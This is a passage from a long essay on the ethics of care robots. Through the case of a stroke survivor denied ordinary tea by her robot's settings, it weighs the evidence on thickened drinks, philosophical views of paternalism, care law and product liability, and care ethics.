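| British guidance | The swallowing assessment, the options with their risks and benefits, and what eating and drinking mean to the person | The decision, advice on safer eating and drinking, and plans for future care | Weekly in hospital if possible, and on later admissions; the person may change their mind |
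| US negotiated risk agreements | The resident's wish, its dangers, and safer alternatives | What the resident and the facility agreed, usually with signatures | It varies, but often when the resident's condition changes |

Critics of the American agreements, including the lawyer Eric Carlson, have argued that they can work as liability waivers. A facility can keep a resident it cannot look after properly and use the signed agreement to defend itself if something goes wrong.

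The same worry applies to dignity of risk in general, since an understaffed care home can describe almost any gap in its care as a resident's choice. Suppose Rosa, who lives in such a home, asks for tea and drinks it slumped in her chair because nobody is free to help her sit up. She did not choose to slump. The Australian statement of rights includes freedom from neglect as well as the right to take risks, and the standards call for enough workers to help residents eat and drink. A provider should therefore ask whether proper care would reduce a risk. If so, it should provide that care first, and only the remaining risk is Rosa's to accept. This is easy to overlook with a robot, because it can bring tea to a resident whom no person has seen for hours.

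Formal procedures can also reduce people's freedom. *Aspiration, risk and risk feeding*, by O'Keeffe and colleagues, criticises Royal College of Physicians guidance on the same subject, out of concern that if a whole team has to be satisfied, its most cautious member will decide. It gives the example of someone who has agreed to thickened drinks and then asks for an ordinary one on a hot summer's day. It suggests that staff would probably refuse or call another meeting to see whether they could allow it. Rosa's request is very similar, and a robot with a fixed setting would not call a meeting to consider it.

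### Who lives with the result

If Rosa dies of pneumonia, her daughter and whoever was on duty will have to live with it. The RCSLT (2024) acknowledges that therapists have learned to eliminate risk, and that taking part in these decisions can make them uneasy. O'Keeffe and his co-authors think much of this unease is a fear of blame. They also think staff often feel guilty about a pneumonia that nobody could have prevented.

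Keeping a record helps with the blame, and the RCSLT recommends one partly to reassure the care workers who help people eat and drink. A record might keep Rosa's daughter from believing that she should have stopped her mother, though it would not lessen her grief.

The daughter's distress gives her a strong claim to be heard but should not give her a veto, because people would then gain more control over Rosa's life the more they worried about her. Physical danger to other people is a separate matter.

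### What thickened drinks prevent, and what they cost

The daughter's rule relies on thickened drinks, a precaution whose value clinicians dispute. Thickened drinks flow more slowly, which gives the airway more time to close. About half of stroke patients inhale food or drink, and a third of those develop pneumonia, according to *Do stroke clinical practice guideline recommendations for the intervention of thickened liquids*, a review of the guidelines. The review also reports that 97% of therapists working with stroke patients use thickened liquids.

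O'Keeffe nevertheless found no good evidence that thickening prevents pneumonia. The best evidence he describes comes from a large two-stage American study. The first stage tested 711 patients with dementia or Parkinson's disease who inhaled thin liquids on an X-ray video. Thickening reduced the share who inhaled on the video, from 68% when they drank thin liquid with their chins tucked down to 53% when they drank the thickest liquid.

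The researchers then assigned 504 people at random to one of three ways of drinking and followed them for three months:

| Way of drinking | Developed pneumonia | Median hospital stay for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Thin liquids, chin down | 9.8% | 6 days |
| Moderately thickened ("nectar") | 8.4% | 4 days |
| Heavily thickened ("honey") | 15.0% | 18 days |

The differences in pneumonia were small enough to be due to chance, and the trial stopped early because more patients would not have changed the result. Dehydration affected 6% of those on thickened liquids and 2% of those on thin ones. The trial is weaker evidence for Rosa because she has had a stroke, while its participants had dementia or Parkinson's disease. They were also all taking some precaution, so the trial did not measure what happens to people who drink tea however they like.

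Some evidence favours the specialist. *Effects of oral intake of water in patients with oropharyngeal dysphagia* (Karagiannis, Chivers and Karagiannis, 2011) compared patients who had only thickened fluids with patients who could also drink water for five days. A later review, *Interventions to Improve Hydration in Older Adults*, reports that average intake among the water drinkers rose from 1,428 to 1,767 millilitres a day, but six of them developed lung complications, compared with none in the other group. Karagiannis and colleagues recommended offering the choice to patients with relatively good mobility, but Rosa cannot walk. O'Keeffe also cites a large trial in which early treatment by swallowing therapists cut chest infections after a stroke by more than half. That treatment combined active therapy with changes to diet, so it is unclear how much the diet contributed.

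Other studies of water are more reassuring. Under a *free water protocol*, patients who inhale thin liquids may drink plain water if they meet strict criteria, keep their mouths clean and have staff monitoring them. *Barriers and facilitators to implementation of the Free Water Protocol*, a 2026 survey of staff in stroke units, reports that studies, mostly in rehabilitation settings, found that patients' chest health did not worsen, but warns that patients in the first days after a stroke may be more vulnerable. Some of these studies are tiny. In *Implementation of a free water protocol*, Gaidos, Hrdlicka and Corbett (2023) saw no harm in the nine patients they analysed. Even if the protocol harmed one patient in four, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no harm in a group of nine.

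It is also hard to apply any of this to tea. A 2025 review, *Barriers and Facilitators to implementation of the Free Water Protocol*, explains that the case for free water rests on the body's ability to absorb small amounts of water from the lungs without damage. Tea with milk and sugar is not plain water, so Rosa's doctors could accept her drinking a glass of water and still worry about her tea.

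The largest recent comparison also left it unclear whether thick liquids help. Alexander Makhnevich and colleagues studied 8,916 patients with dementia and swallowing problems in 11 New York hospitals, matching those on thick liquids with similar patients on thin ones. Links Medicus' *Thick liquids not linked to better outcomes in hospitalized patients with dementia* (2024) reports no significant difference in deaths. HealthDay's *Benefit of Thick Liquids in Alzheimer Disease and Dysphagia Unclear* (2024) reports that patients on thick liquids were less likely to need a breathing tube but more likely to have respiratory complications. The researchers could not confirm how severe anyone's swallowing problem was, according to Consultant360, so one group may have had more severe problems from the start.

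The drawbacks are clearer. O'Keeffe reports that modified diets significantly worsen quality of life, and that patients call thickened drinks "vile" and "awful". When 68 speech therapy students agreed to drink nothing else for 24 hours, all but one disliked it, and common complaints included thirst, headaches and trouble concentrating. In one study of residential care, 75% of the residents who could drink only thickened liquids had biochemical signs of dehydration. Thickener can also slow the absorption of medicines, which is a particular concern with drugs such as the blood thinner warfarin, where the gap between too little and too much is narrow.

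None of this shows that ordinary tea is safe for Rosa, but nobody can tell her with much confidence that thickened tea is safer, and the discomfort of drinking it is certain. The specialist may still be right to recommend thickened tea, especially if Rosa's own tests showed that thickening helped. The recommendation needs checking from time to time. *Aspiration management and rehabilitation*, a 2025 editorial, criticises a "set it and forget it" approach to thickening, and an entry in a robot's settings fits that description well.

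### What happens when staff use fewer restraints

Nursing homes have long used belts, bed rails and chairs with fixed tables to stop residents from falling, but the benefits of these restraints, like those of thickened drinks, are doubtful. In a study published in 1992, Mary Tinetti and colleagues followed 397 residents of American nursing facilities for a year. Falls seriously injured 17% of the residents whom staff restrained and 5% of the others. Staff may have restrained the people who were most likely to fall, so this doesn't prove that restraints cause injuries.

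In 2012 Sascha Köpke and colleagues published a randomised trial in 36 German nursing homes, half of which received training and support to use fewer restraints. Six months later, staff in those homes were restraining about 23% of residents, against 29% in the other homes. Falls and fractures did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the residents who went without restraints seem to have lost little or no safety. The reduction was modest, however, and the trial does not show what would happen if a home gave up restraints altogether.

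The Australian standards allow restrictive practices only as a last resort, in the least restrictive form, for the shortest time needed and with the person's informed consent. Whether a robot's refusal counts as a restrictive practice is debatable. If it does, a permanent setting that Rosa never agreed to would be very hard to defend.

### Which risks are reasonable?

Perske wanted people to take "prudent" risks but didn't explain how to recognise one, and section 23 of the Australian Act sets no upper limit on "personal risks". Without some test, Rosa and the daughter can disagree about whether the tea is reasonable without either having to give a reason.

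O'Keeffe and his co-authors supply most of such a test. They argue that talking about risk is meaningless unless someone specifies a bad outcome, how likely it is, and how severe it would be for this person. The test should also include how important the activity is to the person, since the British guidance has the team ask about this and the Australian right mentions quality of life. Reversibility is worth adding because people can experiment more when they can undo a mistake.

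*Severity* depends on which outcome people have in mind. Someone who chokes on a piece of steak can die within minutes, and O'Keeffe and his co-authors agree that staff feeding a person at high risk of choking may insist on cutting up the meat. They see no justification for similar insistence when the risk is pneumonia from inhaled drinks. Pneumonia can kill Rosa, so the risk from the tea is severe, but pneumonia would usually leave time for treatment.

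*Likelihood* is harder to judge, because nobody has measured the risk of one cup. As a rough illustration, suppose Rosa had the same risk as the people in the American trial who drank thin liquids with their chins down, and that they took six drinks a day. Even if the drinks caused every case of pneumonia, there would be about one case for every 5,500 drinks. One cup a day for a year would then carry a risk of around 6%. The figure that matters for her choice is the *extra* risk compared with thickened tea, which could be much smaller or even zero, since people on thickened drinks got pneumonia too. But her risk could also be much higher, since the six lung complications in the trial by Karagiannis and colleagues came after only days of drinking water.

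The illustration shows why it matters whether Rosa is asking for one cup of tea or for tea every afternoon. Almost any request looks reasonable when considered on its own, so her caregivers should discuss the habit with her. Then they won't need to argue about each cup.

*Reversibility* applies to both the choice and the harm. Rosa can put the cup down after the first sip, and she can give up tea next week if she starts to cough or gets a fever, but she might not recover from pneumonia. A trial period with a review date makes it easier to undo the choice but not the harm.

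Only Rosa can judge how important the tea is to her. Her daughter may know that Rosa has drunk it every afternoon for fifty years, which is useful evidence, but she can't decide for Rosa that thickened tea is nearly as good.

Requiring Rosa to pass this test before she could drink anything would have the same fault as setting the standard of competence too high. The test is better suited to deciding how much help she can expect from others. Nobody has to help her in the most dangerous way available. If she asked for tea while lying flat on her back, a care worker could reasonably say, "Let's sit you up first."

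Ordinary tea, taken sitting up and with a clean mouth, seems a reasonable risk for Rosa. The worst outcome is grave, but the extra danger is uncertain and may be small. She can stop at any time, and she wants the tea enough to ask for it after hearing what it might do to her. Her caregivers have good reason to go through the decision with her again if she has had two chest infections since she started drinking it, or if her specialist has seen on an X-ray that she inhales most of a cup.

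## What gives a caregiver's rule authority

Even if everyone agrees that a cup of ordinary tea, taken sitting up, is a reasonable risk for Rosa, the robot still has "no thin drinks" in its settings, and somebody has to explain why that entry should stop her. A rule can be wise without being binding. If a stranger on a bus tells Rosa to look after her lungs, the advice is right, but she doesn't have to follow it. A rule has *authority* over Rosa only if it still determines what happens after she has heard the reasons for it and disagrees.

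### Five kinds of rule

Rules from very different sources can look identical on a settings screen.

| Kind of rule | Example in Rosa's case | What its authority might rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | The specialist prescribes thickened drinks | Expertise, or Rosa's acceptance of the advice |
| A relative's wish | The daughter enters "no thin drinks" | Rosa's consent, or the daughter's having paid for the robot |
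| A facility's house rule | A care home bans robots from carrying hot drinks in corridors | The safety of other residents, ownership, or the agreement Rosa signed when she moved in |
| A court or guardianship order | A court appoints someone to make decisions about Rosa's diet | Legal power |
| A manufacturer's safety limit | The arm stops when it meets too much resistance | The safety of everyone nearby, and the company's knowledge of the machine |

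The specialist's advice does not legally bind Rosa. In England and the United States, a competent adult may refuse medical treatment even if the refusal will be fatal, so Rosa may decline thickened drinks.

The daughter might answer that she isn't forcing her mother to drink anything, and that a right to refuse one drink doesn't include a right to have someone fetch another. This would be a good answer if she were being asked to make the tea herself, because nobody has to make tea that they think might kill their mother. But the robot is there to do what Rosa's own arms and legs no longer can, so blocking it is closer to hiding the kettle than to declining to help.

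### Is Rosa's own good enough?

The daughter's most natural defence is that the rule is good for her mother. John Stuart Mill rejected this defence in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may coerce competent adults only to prevent harm to others, and that a person's own good is "not a sufficient warrant". In his example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may grab him, since he presumably doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky and the man knows it, the bystander may only warn him. Rosa knows about the risk to her lungs, so Mill would have the robot warn her at most.

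Mill's reasons were partly practical. He thought people usually care more about their own lives than others do, and know their own circumstances better. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin found Mill's position too strict. In *Paternalism* (1972), he argued that rational people know they can be careless or weak-willed, and would agree in advance to limited protection, much as they buy insurance. They would especially want protection from choices that are dangerous and irreversible.

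This is probably the daughter's best philosophical argument, because a fatal pneumonia cannot be undone. But Dworkin also put a heavy burden of proof on whoever interferes. They must show how bad and how likely the harm is, and if they could prevent it without restricting anyone's liberty, they must do so, even if that is more expensive. The daughter would struggle to meet this burden, because nobody knows how much thickening reduces Rosa's risk, and nobody has tried just reminding her of it.

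Joel Feinberg developed the distinction between soft and hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). In his version, soft paternalism allows others to stop a dangerous choice only if it is substantially involuntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Feinberg accepted this but rejected hard paternalism, which overrides fully voluntary choices. He compared a competent adult's control over their own life to the sovereignty of a nation, which other countries aren't entitled to invade just because they think it governs itself badly.

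Critics find Feinberg's view too absolute because it protects a careless whim as firmly as a lifelong commitment. But Rosa has thought about the tea and can say why she wants it, so her request isn't a whim. On Feinberg's view, the robot could withhold the tea while somebody checks that she understands what she is asking for, but not permanently.

### Autonomy above safety

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, Sorell and Draper (2014) similarly argue that robots for older people who can make their own decisions should normally put autonomy first when values conflict. The other values they want these robots to promote are independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They wrote the paper for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion and consulted panels of older people in three countries.

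The argument starts from how people treat younger adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but people don't normally think her disapproval should decide whom he sees. Anyone who wants to treat an older man differently has to point to something about old age that makes him less able to run his own life. Weak legs and ordinary forgetfulness don't justify this, because younger people with the same problems keep their freedom.

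Sorell and Draper also separate autonomy from independence. Someone who chooses to be a sailor but needs a shipping company to hire him is autonomous without being independent. Rosa is in the same position, because she depends on a machine for the tea but the choice of tea is hers.

They would let a user switch off the robot's reminders to use a walking frame if she would rather be bruised for a week than stay in her chair. They would not have the robot obey a request to drop its user from a balcony, because the robot normally could not tell whether the request was competent. They treat a robot that helps someone eat, drink or smoke to excess as a case between these extremes. They compare such cases to disputes in public health without settling them.

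It isn't obvious where the tea belongs on this range. Sorell and Draper say autonomy might win when the worst result is minor harm, or harm that is tolerable and survivable. Taken literally, this would rule out the tea, since pneumonia can kill, but also walking without a frame, since an old person can die after a fall. The threshold only makes sense if it also depends on how likely the worst result is. Their reason for refusing the balcony request, that a robot can't establish that the request is competent, needs a similar limit because it applies to tea too. Most people who ask for tea are competent, and wrongly bringing one cup is much less likely to be fatal than wrongly dropping someone from a balcony.

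Sorell and Draper themselves raise a more serious objection to their framework. It treats relatives as possible threats to the user's autonomy but barely accounts for how hard they work. If Rosa gets pneumonia and comes home weaker, her daughter may have to give up her job. So perhaps the more caregivers have already sacrificed for someone, the less freedom that person should have to take risks with their health.

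Sorell and Draper are not persuaded that autonomous older people necessarily overburden their caregivers, and they generally put the burden of proof on caregivers who want a veto. But part of their reply is that the ACCOMPANY robot is for people with only moderate physical disability, who don't face a conflict between autonomy and heavy dependence. That part doesn't apply to Rosa, who does face this conflict because she cannot walk or make herself a drink, though their conclusion may still be right about her.

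If we accepted this objection, people would lose more freedom the more help they needed. The daughter's sacrifices do entitle her to set limits on her own work. She could tell Rosa that she won't be able to nurse her at home after a bad infection, and Rosa should hear this before she decides. Many relatives don't feel free to say this, but paid help would serve them better than a ban on tea. The objection is more convincing when the user's choice directly adds to someone else's work, for example when a man refuses to use a hoist and expects his wife to lift him.

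### When the rule rests on a view of disability

The daughter may sincerely believe she is responding to a medical risk when she is partly reacting to the fact that the user is in a wheelchair. *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics* (Ghosh, Liedo and Riek, 2024) uses the term *ableist paternalism* for well-meant interference that comes from assuming disabled people need help, rescue or instruction just because they are disabled. It can take the form of unwanted help, talking to an adult as if to a child, or dismissing what someone says they want.

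Ghosh and colleagues give the example of María, an older woman whose recent stroke has affected her memory, sight and balance. She lives alone and refuses both a visiting nurse and a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew lives several hours away and fears she will have another stroke. He offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she dislikes the idea and says she can look after herself. If Matthew imposed the robot, both its presence and every alert it sent without her consent would be paternalistic. Ghosh and colleagues want mother and son to decide together, but they leave open what should happen if the two cannot agree.

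They call this *robot-mediated paternalism*, in which a robot takes part in an action meant to benefit a user who doesn't know the aim or doesn't want it. The robot only mediates because it has no intentions of its own, so they trace its behaviour to its designers. They propose looking for the problem at three levels. In Rosa's case, the first would be the inequality between a daughter who controls the settings and a mother who depends on the machine. The second would be the design process, in which a company decided who could enter a rule and whether the user had to approve it. The third would be the moment when Rosa asks for tea and the robot doesn't move.

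The definition is broad enough to cover a robot that slows down near Rosa's chair for reasons she may not know, which few people would object to. The definition is therefore more useful for finding cases that need a justification than for condemning them all. Ghosh and colleagues accept that good care sometimes overrides a person's decision, as can happen with dementia. A practical check for ableism is to ask whether Rosa's daughter would have tried to stop her from drinking tea if Rosa had the same swallowing problem but could still walk. If the daughter would only have nagged, the swallowing problem alone does not explain the ban.

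Relatives need not stay out of these decisions. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026), a review of 90 papers that draws on writing about disability justice, reports that assistive technology is mostly designed to promote independence, while disabled people also value *interdependence*, or relying on and supporting one another. Rosa might want her daughter's opinion about the tea, and perhaps even a rule that they write together. That rule would have much more authority over her than one she discovered when the robot refused her request.

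### Consent and binding oneself in advance

A rule that Rosa has agreed to is partly her own. Sorell and Draper discuss a related problem, whether a robot may press an older person to do rehabilitation exercises. They suggest the answer may depend on what the person agreed to when the robot came into the home.

People can agree to a rule without having had much choice. In an earlier paper for the same project, *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms*, Draper and Sorell (2012) mention the concern that providers may one day give older people "this or nothing" choices. If Rosa could have the robot only with "no thin drinks" switched on, her signature shows that she wanted the robot, but it is little evidence of what she thought of the rule. Consent given in March also doesn't last forever, and her asking for tea in June is fairly good evidence that she has changed her mind.

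But she might have made the rule because she expected to change her mind. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and orders them to ignore him if he begs to be let go. Rosa could likewise tell the robot on Monday, "I always want tea when I'm tired, and then I lie awake worrying about my lungs. Don't bring me any after six, even if I insist," and then insist on tea at eight in the evening on Tuesday.

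Rosa is competent on both days, which makes this harder than an advance instruction for a time when she can no longer decide. One could argue that Rosa on Monday has no more right to command Rosa on Tuesday than her daughter has. But if a later request always cancelled the arrangement at once, nobody could use a robot to help them keep a resolution, and many people would like that help. Mill denied that people could sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up for good. The same reasoning counts against a rule that Rosa could never revoke.

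A delay that Rosa chooses herself avoids both problems. She could specify that any cancellation takes effect the next morning. The robot would remind her on Tuesday evening of what she asked for, offer her something else, and bring the tea on Wednesday if she still wanted it. Only Rosa should be able to set this kind of rule, and she should be free to choose a shorter delay or none. The daughter's entry doesn't qualify, even if Rosa might have chosen something similar.

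### Law, ownership and expertise

A daughter has no general legal power over a competent parent. Under the English Mental Capacity Act, the Court of Protection can make a decision about someone's welfare only if the person lacks capacity to make it. A relative who holds a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare faces a similar limit. The High Court has separate powers to protect adults who have capacity but are being coerced. None of this helps Rosa's daughter, because Rosa has the capacity to decide whether to drink tea and nobody is coercing her.

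American guardianship law varies by state, and some orders transfer nearly all of a person's decisions to a guardian. Such an order could cover a woman who is able to decide about tea, and following it might wrong her. Still, a robot that ignored court orders whenever its user seemed sensible would endanger people whom the orders rightly protect. The robot should follow an order only within its exact terms, so an order about money wouldn't restrict what the user drinks. It should also help the user contact a lawyer or the court, even if the guardian would rather it didn't.

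Paying for the robot is a better reason to set limits that protect it, such as keeping it out of the rain, than to set limits that use it to control Rosa. If Rosa's daughter lent her a car, the daughter could forbid her to take it off-road. But a landlord who owns a kitchen cannot decide what the tenant eats, and whoever pays for the robot may likewise feel entitled to more control than payment justifies.

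Owners do have some power to take a robot back. Sorell and Draper see no objection to removing an unused, state-funded device that has a single purpose. Removing a robot with many functions is more serious, because the user loses all of them. If the daughter took the robot away over a cup of tea, Rosa might also lose her way of picking things up and calling for help. The more a user depends on a robot, the less its owner should be able to enforce a rule by threatening to remove it.

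The specialist's claim to authority rests on knowing more about swallowing than Rosa does. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by judging for themselves. This is why it makes sense to follow a pharmacist's advice about which drugs not to mix. Raz also recognised that on some matters, it can be more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly.

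The specialist can tell Rosa how thin liquid reaches the lungs, so she has good reason to listen, and the robot has good reason to repeat the advice. But the specialist has no special knowledge of how much she values an afternoon cup of tea. Specialists also disagree about how much thickening helps, which makes it harder to show that Rosa would do better by deferring to this one. A manufacturer has a stronger claim about its own machine, because Rosa cannot test how hard the arm can safely press against her mouth and probably doesn't want to.

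### Danger to other people

If a grandchild is playing between the kitchen and Rosa's chair, Rosa cannot accept the risk of a scald on the child's behalf. The child's safety can justify a rule without Rosa's consent and regardless of what anyone thinks is good for her, and even Mill would accept that justification.

But almost any risk to Rosa also affects somebody else. Her daughter would grieve, a care worker might face an inquiry, and taxpayers might pay for her hospital bed. If all of these counted as third-party risk, Rosa would have almost no risky choices left to make for herself. These effects are better left out, because they reach other people only through what happens to her, and people who can walk impose similar ones on their families all the time, for example by skiing.

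A rule that protects other people should also fit the danger. To keep hot tea from scalding a nearby child, the robot could wait until the child has moved, use a cup with a tight lid, or let the tea cool in the kitchen. A rule against thin drinks would not protect the child, since thickened tea can scald just as badly.

### A legal model for restricting someone

American regulators have already written a test for restrictions in a related setting. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for care that keeps people out of institutions. When a care provider owns or controls the housing, 42 CFR 441.301, in the eCFR's *Home and Community-Based Services*, gives residents several freedoms, including visitors of their choosing and "access to food at any time". The Congressional Research Service's *Medicaid Home and Community-Based Settings Final Rule* (2014)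 names group homes and assisted living facilities as examples of such housing. Under this regulation, a provider that owns or controls the housing has extra duties towards residents but no general right to control them.

A provider that wants to limit one of these freedoms must document eight things in the resident's care plan. The regulation is a useful model for judging the rule Rosa's daughter set, although it would not bind her in a private home and it mentions food but not drinks.

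| What the provider must document | How the daughter's rule does |
|---|---|
| A specific need, assessed for this individual | It may pass, if the specialist examined Rosa's own swallowing and did not rely only on her having had a stroke |
| Positive support that people tried first | It fails unless someone has already helped her with posture and mouth care |
| Less intrusive methods that people tried and that did not work | It fails, because nobody has tried a reminder before each drink |
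| A clear description, in proportion to the need | It is clear, but it treats a sip of water like a pot of tea |
| Regular collection of data on whether the restriction works | It fails, although the robot could record drinks and infections if Rosa agreed |
| Time limits for reviewing whether the restriction is still necessary | It fails, because the setting has no end date |
| The individual's informed consent | It fails, because Rosa hasn't agreed |
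| An assurance that the restriction will cause no harm | It is doubtful, because people on thickened drinks may drink too little |

The daughter could fix most of these failures in a few weeks by trying reminders, narrowing the rule, adding a review date and asking the specialist to monitor how much her mother drinks. But the rule also needs consent, which only Rosa can give. If Rosa did agree, the rule would no longer be paternalistic, so the regulation offers no way to override a competent resident for her own good.

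The other seven conditions still matter because they protect people whose consent is weak. A resident who is afraid of losing her room may sign anything. If the provider also has to show a real need and prove that it tried gentler methods, her signature alone isn't enough to impose a bad rule. The default also favours the resident, because staff have to justify the restriction in writing, whereas a negotiated risk agreement explains why the resident may do what she wants.

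The regulation also has the individual lead the planning, with help from people she chooses. The process must include guidelines on conflicts of interest and a way to resolve disagreements. The state must have the plan reviewed at least every 12 months, and earlier if her needs change significantly or she asks. If she files a grievance, the people who decide it cannot have taken part in the earlier decision. Rosa's objection to the rule would therefore go to someone other than the daughter who wrote it.

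### What care providers and makers answer for

In common-law countries, including England and the United States, care providers have a legal duty to take reasonable care of the people they look after. That duty can justify some limits, but many are set out of fear of a lawsuit, which doesn't justify them. If Rosa became ill, a court would probably ask what staff had told her, how they had made drinking safer and how quickly they had responded. A record of her informed choice would help a provider defend letting the robot bring tea, but it would not excuse letting the robot continue for months while nobody looked into her repeated chest infections.

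The maker's duties mainly concern the machine. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the international safety standard ISO 13482, covers three types of personal care robot: mobile servants such as Rosa's, physical assistants and machines that carry people. It addresses the hazards of using them, including physical contact with people, but excludes robots that are medical devices. According to the standard, no complete, internationally recognised data existed on how hard an impact has to be to cause pain or injury. ISO's *Robotics* describes a second edition for service robots, which had reached its final draft by mid-2026 and will replace the 2014 text.

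A standard like this supports a limit on how fast the arm moves near Rosa's face, but it does not obviously support a limit on what she drinks. A company could put "no thin drinks for stroke patients" among its factory settings and call it a safety limit, but the rule would still protect only the user, from a drink that is just as risky when a person hands it to her.

Companies selling in Europe face new rules this month under the revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the directive now covers AI and other software and allows claims for psychological harm. An update from another law firm, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, adds that the directive makes claims easier to prove and widens companies' duty to disclose evidence.

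The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made that date one day earlier. Older robots stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new ones. This matters for a robot that receives new software every few months. Member states have until 9 December to change their national laws, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many were behind schedule in the middle of the year.

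A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A kettle isn't defective just because someone with a swallowing problem drinks what it heats. But people might reasonably expect a robot that stores Rosa's prescription to remind her of the risk, or to stop if she is lying flat. No court has yet applied the new rules to such a case. The company might also face a claim if its robot withheld drinks until the user became dehydrated.

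The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, covers the safety of machines, including many robots. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act would have added a second set of requirements for AI in those machines, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed this. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act. But the European Commission has to write the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into the machinery rules, according to the explainer *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A robot that counts as a medical device must also meet medical device law.

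### Limits that no user can waive

Rosa cannot waive a limit that protects somebody else, such as the rule against carrying boiling water past a child. She also should not be able to switch off the robot's basic safety functions, including its emergency stop, collision avoidance and limit on arm force, because visitors and care workers share the room with the robot, and a user has no practical way to check what it would do without these functions. Within the safe range, she should be free to have the arm move faster or the robot come closer.

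A valid court order also remains binding until a court changes it, though Rosa can challenge it. A robot should refuse a request that would almost certainly kill its user, such as the one on the balcony, even if the user claims to be competent. Some countries let competent adults obtain help to die, but they require people to check the request first, and a spoken command to a machine skips those checks.

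Under the European directive, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to exclude or reduce its liability to an injured person. So although Rosa can accept the risk that tea poses to her lungs, she cannot sign away her claim against the manufacturer if a defective arm drops the cup in her lap and injures her.

"No thin drinks" is not a limit of this kind, because it protects only Rosa, no court has ordered it, and serving ordinary tea does not make the robot itself less safe as a machine. She can waive the rule by saying that she understands the risk and wants the tea, unless she made the rule herself and chose a delay for cancelling it.

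## What care ethics adds

Rosa can waive the rule, so the robot may bring her the tea. But questions remain about why she wants it, what her daughter is so afraid of, and how the two of them and the specialist will deal with each other tomorrow. *Care ethics* is a group of moral theories that start from questions like these. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, most accounts trace these theories to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who in the mid-1980s accused traditional moral theory of male bias. They defended a "voice of care" as an alternative to thinking in terms of rights and justice.

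### Care as a process

Several writers on robots have taken up the political theorist Joan Tronto's version of care ethics. *Creating Caring Institutions* (Tronto, 2010) divides care into four phases, and *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* lists the virtue she attached to each. Her book *Caring Democracy* (2013) adds a fifth phase, "caring with", in which citizens share the work of care fairly.

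| Phase | Virtue | Example from Rosa's case |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about: noticing a need | Attentiveness | Someone notices that Rosa leaves most of her thickened tea |
| Caring for: taking responsibility for meeting it | Responsibility | The daughter promises to ask the specialist about it |
| Care giving: doing the work | Competence | Someone sits Rosa up and brings a drink she can manage |
| Care receiving: finding out whether the care met the need | Responsiveness | Rosa says what the drink was like, and somebody acts on her answer |
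| Caring with: sharing the work fairly | Solidarity | Public services pay for help, so the daughter isn't the only one on call |

The daughter noticed a danger and took responsibility for it, but her rule, "no thin drinks", gives Rosa no chance to say how it suits her. Tronto thinks that any institution that treats needs as fixed will probably get them wrong and do harm. She also warns that experts who arrange care tend to treat suggestions from the people receiving it as obstruction. Rosa's request for thin tea is evidence that thickened tea isn't working for her, and a robot that recorded the request only as an attempt to break a rule would lose that evidence.

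Competent care includes not helping too much. Wilson, Lee and colleagues, in *Autonomy and Dignity*, apply the principles of occupational therapists to robots. They describe a robot that helps a person sort medicines. It begins with encouragement and gives more direct instructions only if the person struggles. In the same way, a robot could make tea for Rosa, who can't make it herself, but let her hold the cup if she is able.

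### Dependency and the ability to choose

The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay argued in *Love's Labor* (1999) that theories of justice describe society as a group of independent equals, and so leave out people who depend on others and the people who look after them. Caregivers put someone else's needs ahead of their own, which makes them vulnerable in turn, and Kittay thinks society owes them support. Her model is the doula, who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby.

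Care ethics suggests treating the daughter's fear as a need that somebody should meet, though the fear doesn't give her a veto over the tea. If she lies awake wondering who would notice a fever, a nurse she can phone at night might help her more than winning the argument about drinks.

*Relational autonomy* is the view that relationships build and sustain a person's ability to choose. Rosa can decide about tea partly because a specialist explained the risk and because people take her answers seriously. Relationships can also weaken this ability. If every request for tea starts a quarrel, she may stop asking, and her daughter may take the silence for agreement. Philosophers call it an *adaptive preference* when someone adjusts what they want to fit what is available. Pareto and Coeckelbergh (2024), in *Social Assistive Robotics*, count such preferences as a threat to freedom.

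They also draw on the idea of freedom as *non-domination*. On this view, people are unfree if someone else has the power to interfere with their choices at will, even if that person never does. Suppose the daughter allows tea but can forbid it again from her phone whenever she likes. Rosa can then have tea only while she stays on good terms with her daughter. To make Rosa free in this sense, the company would have to design the robot so that nobody could restore the rule without her agreement.

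### Two conversations about tea

When Rosa asks for tea one Thursday, the robot remarks that she usually asks on Thursdays. She explains that her daughter used to come for tea that day. Since the prescription, her daughter has visited in the mornings instead, because she feels guilty about drinking tea in front of her mother. Rosa says she minds drinking alone more than she minds what's in the cup. The robot offers to phone her daughter, and Rosa accepts. The following Thursday, they drink thickened tea together.

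Rosa had asked for tea, but she was missing the visits. A robot that simply put her autonomy first would have brought the tea, and one that put her safety first would have withheld it, but both would have left her alone. Still, the robot must not decide for her that company would do instead of tea. Only Rosa can say that, and she might want both.

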